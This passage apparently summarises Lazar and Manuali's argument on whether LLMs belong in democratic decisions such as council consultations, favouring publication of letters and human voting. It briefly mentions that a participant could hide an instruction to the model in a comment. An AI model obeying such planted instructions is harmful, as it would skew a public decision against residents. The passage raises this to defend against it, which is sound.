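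A council can reduce this power by letting opponents put their own texts on the ballot, including texts they wrote with other LLMs. It should also publish the prompt and the participants' contributions, because someone could hide an instruction to the model in a comment. Lazar and Manuali expect such attempts when the stakes are high. Even with these measures, ratification shows only that people preferred the text to the alternatives on offer.

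### Keeping LLMs out of the decision

Lazar and Manuali would rather not rely on these safeguards. They think a procedure for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote can meet these standards if a constitution protects basic rights and permanent minorities. LLMs do not meet them, and Lazar and Manuali suspect LLMs never will.

Lazar and Manuali see more promising uses in informal public debate. LLMs could moderate online discussions and rank posts in ways that discourage extremism. They could also translate or simplify official documents and help people who can't find the advice they need on a government website. Lazar and Manuali would even allow some of the same deliberation tools if people use them to learn what others think and not to settle disagreements. They did not consider the models of 2025 reliable enough for these roles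 but thought developers could train and test models for that purpose.

Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, and consultations lie close to it. A summary of residents' letters doesn't decide anything, but the council may rely on it when it votes. They accept that LLMs could become useful for writing such summaries if researchers first work out what makes one good. They object to summaries that officials or participants take at face value.

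Some of the checks are also harder when LLMs are used in informal debate. An auditor can draw a sample of 300 letters from a consultation, but a system that ranks posts shows each person something different, and nobody votes to ratify the result. If an LLM ranks posts about the clinic lower, there may be no published record that shows it.

A city could follow their advice by publishing the letters, with private details removed, and letting residents, newspapers and campaign groups summarise them with whatever models they like. The council would treat these summaries as arguments, check the claims that matter against the letters, and then vote. If the traders' summary mentioned the clinic and the city's did not, someone could point out the omission before the vote.
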